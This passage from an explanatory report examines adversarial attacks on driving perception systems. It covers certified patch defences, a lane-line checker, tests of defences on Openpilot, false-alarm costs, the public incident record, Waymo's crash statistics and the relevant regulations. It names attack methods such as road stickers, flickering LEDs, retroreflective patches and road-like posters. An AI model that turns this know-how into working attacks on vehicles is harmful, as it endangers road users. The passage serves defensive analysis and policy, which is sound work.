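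4. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. Suppose it does, and someone adds a patch. At least one mask hides the patch, so at least one version gets the correct label in the first round. If all the labels agree, they are therefore all correct. If the correct label is in the minority, the version with the patch hidden keeps that label under every second mask, and the software returns it. A wrong minority label is rejected, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct label.

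On ImageNet, with patches that could appear anywhere, about 66% of test pictures had both a correct label and a proof that no patch covering 1% of the picture could change it. The share was 62% for patches covering 2% and 59% for 3%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed near 84%. A picture without a proof may or may not be vulnerable. The defence gives classifiers real protection against a plausible threat, since patches covering 2% of the image made an undefended network give the attacker's label about half the time.

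The guarantee covers only patches up to the chosen size. A larger patch may not fit under any mask, and the part left visible can still control the model's answer. Raising the size limit means hiding more of the image, because each mask must be larger than the patch. A square patch covering 2% of a 224-pixel image is 32 pixels wide and can start at 193 positions along each side. With six masks in each direction, each mask must cover the patch at 33 of those positions, so it must be 64 pixels wide. Each of the 36 masks then hides 8% of the image, and two together can hide 16%, which may include the object itself.

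The guarantee also fails against several patches, because hiding one leaves the others visible. The developer could use pairs of masks, but the first round would then need more than 600 versions of each picture instead of 36, and the proof would have to hold with up to four masks at once, covering as much as a third of the image. A proof for one small patch would not have covered the black and white stickers on the stop sign, which were separate pieces. A road patch that fills much of the camera's view is also far too large for such a proof.

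### A second network that checks lane lines

Another kind of defence leaves the vulnerable model unchanged and checks its output. In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner built a small, three-layer network that classifies each line a lane detector reports as real or fake. Their software fits a smooth curve to the reported line, extracts the pixels on either side of the curve, and straightens them into a narrow strip, in which a real line runs down the middle however the road bends. The network then classifies this strip. They trained it on real lines and on invented ones that start on a real line and drift away from it.

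The researchers attacked LaneNet, a research lane detector, on recorded road images. The checker caught 96% of the false lines from a faint digital attack over the whole picture, and 90% when the attack also targeted the checker. It caught about 98% of the false lines from adaptive patch attacks. Checking slowed the system only from 29.8 to 27 frames a second.

Those results come from a checker setting that wrongly rejects about 5% of real lines. A less strict setting reduces these false alarms but misses more attacks.

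| Real lines wrongly rejected | Missed: digital attack | Missed: adaptive digital attack | Missed: adaptive patch on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

At 27 frames a second and two lines per frame, a 5% error rate means nearly three false alarms every second. A 1% rate would still mean one about every two seconds, and the checker would miss half of the adaptive digital attacks. A car could wait for five rejections in a row before reacting, which would take about a fifth of a second. The road patch would move the car less than a centimetre in that time. But the paper counts each frame separately, so it does not show how often errors come in long runs.

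The adaptive attack was also fairly weak. The step that straightens the line has no usable gradient, so Xu and colleagues attacked the lane detector first and the checker second, and the second attack partly undid the first. Repeating the two stages up to four times made the attack easier to detect. Past defences that relied on hidden gradients suggest that an attacker with a smooth approximation of the straightening step would do better, but Xu and colleagues leave that attack to future work. Their patches were weak too, because they distorted lines only near the patch. The largest would cover about three feet square of road, much less than the Dirty Road Patch.

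The checker decides whether there is a line where the detector reports one, so it would probably accept a complete false line painted on the road, though the researchers did not test this. They also do not settle what a car should do after the checker rejects a line.

### Defences tested on driving software

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences on the same driving tasks. In one test, Openpilot's model estimated the distance to the car ahead in recorded video, and the researchers digitally altered the area around that car. The table gives the average error under the strongest attack. A positive error means the model overestimated the distance.

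| Defence | Car ahead within 20 m | Car ahead at 60–80 m | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +8.5 m | none |
| Blurring (median filter) | +25.6 m | +2.2 m | about 20 ms |
| Fewer brightness levels | +28.9 m | +0.9 m | about 20 ms |
| Random resizing, borders or noise | +5.0 m | −21.3 m | about 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | +5.8 m | +1.5 m | none |
| Repair by an image generator | +5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 s |

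Three of the defences removed most of the error at close range, where it is most dangerous. The random changes introduced a new error at long range, making a car 70 metres away appear less than 50 metres away, which could cause unnecessary braking. The image generator is far too slow, since a car at 50 mph travels between 22 and 45 metres in the time the generator takes to repair one image.

Adversarial training looks best in the table, but it made the model much worse at handling plain random noise, which had hardly affected the original model. With this noise added, the retrained model placed cars 60 to 80 metres away about 43 metres too close on average. Chen and colleagues think the training improved close-range estimates at the expense of distant ones. However, the retrained model's other errors at that range were all below 2 metres, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies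 on this explanation.

They also tested a detector on stop signs. Random noise lowered its mean average precision to 70%, while the strongest attack left it at 95%. The warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list indicate that the strongest attack was not working properly, so this part of the study provides little evidence about defences. It does show, however, that training on one attack can increase vulnerability to another. After training on examples made with the stop-sign sticker method, the detector's mean average precision under the one-step attack fell from 73% to 41%.

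The researchers appear to have computed their attacks on the original models and then applied the defences, so the attacks did not take the defences into account. The random changes that worked so well at close range are based on the same resizing defence whose accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero in 2018. An attacker who knew about any of these defences would probably do more damage than the table shows.

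### Cross-checks and the cost of false alarms

A car can also check its camera model's output against information the attacker has not changed. A map of speed limits would expose errors such as some Teslas reading a taped sign as 85 mph, and a map of lane directions would expose a lane leading into oncoming traffic. A map can also store the position of a stop sign that a patch hides. It cannot help detect a hidden pedestrian, so the car also needs lidar, radar or another sensor that measures distance independently. Automatic braking used such a measurement in the Openpilot simulations.

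A map check is only as precise as the car's estimate of its own position. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, while a car on an American highway reaches the edge of its lane after moving about 0.7 metres sideways. A check against the planned route can therefore reject a turn in the wrong direction but may miss a slow drift across a lane line. Detecting such a drift requires a detailed lane map and a way to locate the car on it to within a few tens of centimetres.

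Maps also go out of date. When roadworks move a lane or lower a speed limit, only the camera is right. The car could always obey the lower of the map's and the camera's speed limits, which would defeat the tape on the 35 mph sign. But an attacker could then slow traffic with a false low limit. The car has no such cautious choice for lane lines, because steering left and right can be equally dangerous.

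The main drawback of any such check is false alarms on trips without an attack. Suppose one trip in a million passes an adversarial sign or road marking, and a monitor catches 98% of these but also raises a false alarm on one trip in a thousand. It would raise about a thousand false alarms for every attack it caught. Drivers who get that many false warnings learn to ignore them, and a car that brakes hard each time may cause more collisions than the attacks would.

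The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how the car responds to them. If it only ignores a suspicious line for half a second and follows the lane it detected earlier, a false alarm does almost no harm, so the check can raise an alarm on weak evidence. Emergency braking needs much stronger evidence. Handing control back to the driver falls somewhere in between, and it helps only if the alarm comes early enough for the driver to take the wheel.

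## Likelihood of real attacks, safety evidence and regulation

The last example assumed a one-in-a-million rate of adversarial signs and markings, but nobody has measured the true rate. There is no publicly known case of anyone outside research using an adversarial sign, patch or road marking against a car on a public road.

### The public record up to December 2026

A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 for sticker or fake-sign attacks on robotaxis found research demonstrations and crude interference, but no such attack on a road. The search did not cover every entry in the public incident databases. The best known, the AI Incident Database, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

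The AI Incident Database entry *Tesla Autopilot's Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* covers the road stickers that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane. The database's editors have since downgraded it from an "incident", which involves an alleged harm or near-harm, to an "issue", which is a harm that might happen.

The absence of attacks from incident databases is weak evidence that none happened. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (2026) notes that the main databases consist of incidents reported in the news media. A sticker attack would therefore appear in them only if someone noticed the stickers, connected them with the car's behaviour and told a reporter. A driver who grabs the wheel after a sudden swerve is more likely to blame the car. US regulators also require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026)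 describes, but such a report would probably list a perception error as the cause unless an investigator examined the road. The same doubt applies to Tesla's 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by the research.

People do interfere with driverless cars, but usually by much simpler means than adversarial attacks. In Denver in the autumn of 2026, a man repeatedly stopped his Toyota in front of Waymo robotaxis, trapped them with orange traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports more than 30 incidents. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Toyota is registered to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor. A company representative put the total cost at roughly $2,000,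 and the district attorney's office did not press charges because it saw no damage.

The cars recognised the cones correctly and stopped, as they should at a closed road, so the cones are not adversarial examples. A more accurate image model would not have helped, because the man exploited a sensible driving rule.

Ordinary errors, which involve no attacker, are a separate category. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days later. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

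People do deliberately deceive image-recognition software when they have a steady reason to. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of people who illegally stream boxing matches and crop the picture, or film a television screen, to get past copyright filters. Spammers put their text into images to get past filters too. On the road, the clearest motive is to avoid number-plate cameras. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) warns that drivers in Florida who use such a sticker could still go to jail. These drivers want to avoid being identified, not to make another car crash.

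### Knocking over the stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues think this preference for crude methods is to be expected. Their criticism comes from within the field, as co-author Ian Goodfellow helped introduce the fast gradient sign method. They ask what an attacker wants, what the attacker is free to change, and whether slightly altering an image is the easiest way to get the result.

In the stop sign example, the attacker wants driverless cars to crash at a junction. This attacker doesn't need to be subtle, and could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over works against every detector, at any distance and in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A sticker computed to fool a detector takes expertise to make and may not work on the car that arrives.

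Even without attackers, a driverless car has to cope with stop signs that are missing or have been blown over by the wind, either by approaching junctions carefully or by using a map. A car that can do this should also cope with many attacks that hide a sign. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs.

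"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing example of a real product whose attacker would need a change indistinguishable from the original. A driver who wants to defeat a speed camera can use fake mud or a clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs. These also work when a person reviews the picture, whereas an adversarial plate would fool only the software. RAND's assessment of military risk also found that ordinary concealment is often cheaper.

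According to *Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024), a real attacker usually lacks the model's weights and training data, cannot easily tamper with the sensors, and cannot control weather or traffic. Simple changes to the input often work better than attacks transferred from a substitute model. In the tests on production cars, published attacks failed for 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, which is consistent with the view that real attacks are difficult.

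Keeping a car's software secret hinders attackers less than it might seem. Openpilot's code is public, and the researchers who fooled the Tesla had reverse-engineered its software. An attacker who can buy the target car can test attacks on it in private for as long as they like.

### What a subtle attack adds

The comparison with a fallen sign leaves out what happens afterwards. Human drivers notice a missing stop sign, somebody reports it and the authorities put it back. An attack that people overlook can stay in place. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe several designed with this in mind:

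- GhostStripe uses flickering LEDs. Many cameras read a picture row by row, so light that changes very quickly leaves coloured stripes across the image, while a person sees steady light. The stripes can make a sign recognition system misread the sign.
- Retroreflective patches look harmless by day. At night they return the light of the car's own headlights and change how the sign appears to its camera.
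- AdvRoad posters resemble the road surface but make camera-based 3D detectors report an object that isn't there. Its developers tested them physically as well as digitally.

Some other attacks in the same survey support the sceptics. In one, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier identified the sign as 80 km/h. The attack required no computed pattern or access to the model.

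A lasting attack can cause a crash even with a low success rate. If each passing car has a chance q of crashing, the chance of at least one crash in N passes is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

If q is one in a thousand and there are a thousand passes, the result is 63%. A driver-assistance company could truthfully say that its drivers prevent 99.9% of such crashes, and the marking would still probably cause one. The formula slightly overstates the attacker's chance of success because it treats the passes as independent. If the stickers don't fool a particular software version, they may fail on every car that runs it. They may also succeed on every such car, which is more worrying for a large fleet with identical software.

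An attacker can also deny a subtle change more easily, because a scuffed sign or a dirty patch of asphalt doesn't look deliberate, as a bag over a sign does. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker may benefit from deniability and from a longer delay before anyone notices, but they reply that neither requires an invisible change. An attacker whose subtle version fails can use a more visible one, so a defence against faint perturbations alone provides little security. This is a good objection to much of the research on defences, but it doesn't make the road stickers or the dirty road patch any less plausible, since both are visible changes that a driver may ignore.

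The sceptical argument also works best for attacks that hide something. Removing a sign cannot steer a car out of its lane. An attacker could paint a false line instead, but in simulation this worked about half as often as the dirty road patch, and a bold white line across a lane would look wrong to human drivers. A computed marking therefore has an advantage for an attacker who wants to affect only automated cars. Probably very few people have that aim, the necessary skill and no easier target.

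Some of the errors can occur without an attacker. Fence bars, for example, can have the same effect as the pattern that the University of Florida team projected. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to fix such a weakness even if it is certain that nobody will exploit it.

### How common attacks must be to justify a defence

A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy makes sense only if attacks are common enough or harmful enough. Suppose it costs a percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and gains b points on attacked ones. It reduces the total number of errors if attacked pictures make up more than

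a / (a + b)

of everything the model processes. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model beat the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Nobody believes that 7% of road signs are adversarial.

That threshold treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes a / (a + kb). With a loss of 1 point and a gain of 50, the defence is worthwhile once about 2% of pictures are attacked if all errors are equally harmful, or about one in 50,000 if errors under attack are a thousand times worse. The ratio could be that large, because an attacker can choose a blind bend or a busy junction, while most ordinary misreadings last only a frame or two and cause no harm.

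Gilmer and colleagues disagree among themselves about how to weigh ordinary errors. Their main text treats a defence that raises the ordinary error rate as a loss of security, since an attacker can wait for a natural mistake. Goodfellow dissents in a separate passage, arguing that an attacker cares less about how many errors exist than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His view seems more accurate for cars, because an attacker needs an error that will recur when the next car arrives and has little use for one that occurs once in unusual light.

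### What Waymo's crash record covers

Supporters of driverless cars can point to Waymo's own safety analysis, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Sataua reports that the company found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

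An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. The reduction was 68%, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. At those rates, Waymo had about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference too large to be chance.

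These averages hide variation. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo's cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps, so their record is weak evidence about a Level 2 car that steers by camera.

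The average is the right starting point for a passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi. It includes any attacks that occurred, and there were evidently few or none. But a manufacturer or regulator cannot learn from it how the cars would respond if someone began to attack them.

### What a clean record can prove

The limit is easiest to see with a record that contains no failures at all. Suppose a car goes through n independent, randomly chosen trials, each with the same unknown chance p of failure. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

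(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A thousand trials without a failure give a limit of 0.3%. The approximation is rough when there are few trials. For ten drives it gives 30%, while the exact limit is the 26% mentioned earlier.

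Suppose that none of Waymo's 270 million miles included a crash caused by an adversarial sign or marking. Treating each mile as a trial gives an upper limit of about one such crash per 90 million miles. But that rate depends on both how often the cars meet adversarial scenes and how often they crash when they do. If they met m such scenes without crashing, the chance of a crash per scene is below about 3/m. Nobody knows m, and it may be zero, in which case the record is compatible with a car that crashes in every adversarial scene.

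Driving more test miles does not establish safety if an attacker can choose the conditions. If a perception model fails in one scene in a million, a test on 10,000 random scenes would find no failures 99% of the time. The resulting upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate would be correct for random scenes. But an attacker who finds one of the failing scenes and rebuilds it at a junction can push the failure rate there close to 100%. The limit does not apply to cars passing that junction because the scene they encounter is no longer random.

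An attacker can use the same arithmetic to estimate how long a search will take. About three million random tries give a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a million scenes. The search behind the Toyota wrap ran roughly 31 million tests, which would give the same chance of finding a one-in-ten-million failure even if the tests were random, and that search also used earlier results to guide later tests. An attacker who has the gradient needs far fewer tries. Gilmer and colleagues cite a study with an artificial dataset in which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model misclassified fewer than one in a hundred million random examples.

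Testing how a car copes with attacks requires someone to attack it. A failed attack shows only that this attacker could not succeed with the time and access they had, and such evidence is hard to express as a number.

### What the rules require

The main rules for vehicles divide the problem between security, which concerns attackers, and safety, which concerns faults and limitations.

Countries that apply UN Regulation 155, including those of the EU and Japan, approve a vehicle type only if its manufacturer has a certified system for managing cyber risks. In the EU, the regulation has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. The manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them and test whether its protections work. It must also monitor attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year, so the authorities may hold information on real attacks that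 no public database contains. The regulation's list of threats deals mostly with networks, software updates and data. It does not name adversarial images, and it is open to interpretation whether stickers on a public road count as a cyber threat to the vehicle. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists Regulation 155 among several UN rules that need further development for more highly automated cars.

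ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera misreads a worn line in low sun. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, including unknown ones, and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also covers foreseeable driver misuse but not cybersecurity threats. ISO 21448 therefore applies when a car mistakes an old strip of paint for a lane line, but the security rules apply if an attacker put an identical strip there.

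ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this safety work to machine-learning components. It covers topics such as the choice of training data and the evidence that a model is safe enough for its task. Developers may need to demonstrate robustness, among other properties, but the document sets no standard attack that every model must withstand. ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

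Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these rules to name adversarial examples in binding law. It requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, with measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause a mistake. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* says that the Act treats many components of automated driving as high-risk. This is correct, but Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes future rules for vehicles.

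The EU AI Act's timetable has limited bearing on cars, because neither of its main start dates for high-risk systems would apply Article 15 to them directly. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates. Medical devices are in a different part of the Act, and as adopted it does apply Article 15 to high-risk diagnostic software of the kind that the medical image attacks targeted.

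The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its latest taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and describes the known defences and their limits. It gives engineers and regulators a common vocabulary but imposes no duties.

| Document | Force | Test against adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
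| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where countries apply it | Manufacturer must test its protections; adversarial images not named |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | None; leaves out deliberate attacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | No set test |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, but not directly for cars | Measures "where appropriate"; no set test |
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Guidance | None |

None of the five requires a manufacturer to show that a car withstands a specified adversarial attack. Regulation 155 comes closest in practice, because an approval authority could decide that the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover altered signs and markings and ask for test results.

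Writing a fixed test into law would be harder. If the regulator published a set of altered signs, manufacturers could train their models on those signs and pass without making the models much safer against other alterations. Requiring certified defences would avoid this, but they cover changes too small to matter on a road. A more useful rule might give an independent team access to the car's software and a set amount of time to make it fail on a closed track. The regulator would still have to decide which failures are serious enough to block approval and how much of the test to repeat after each software update.
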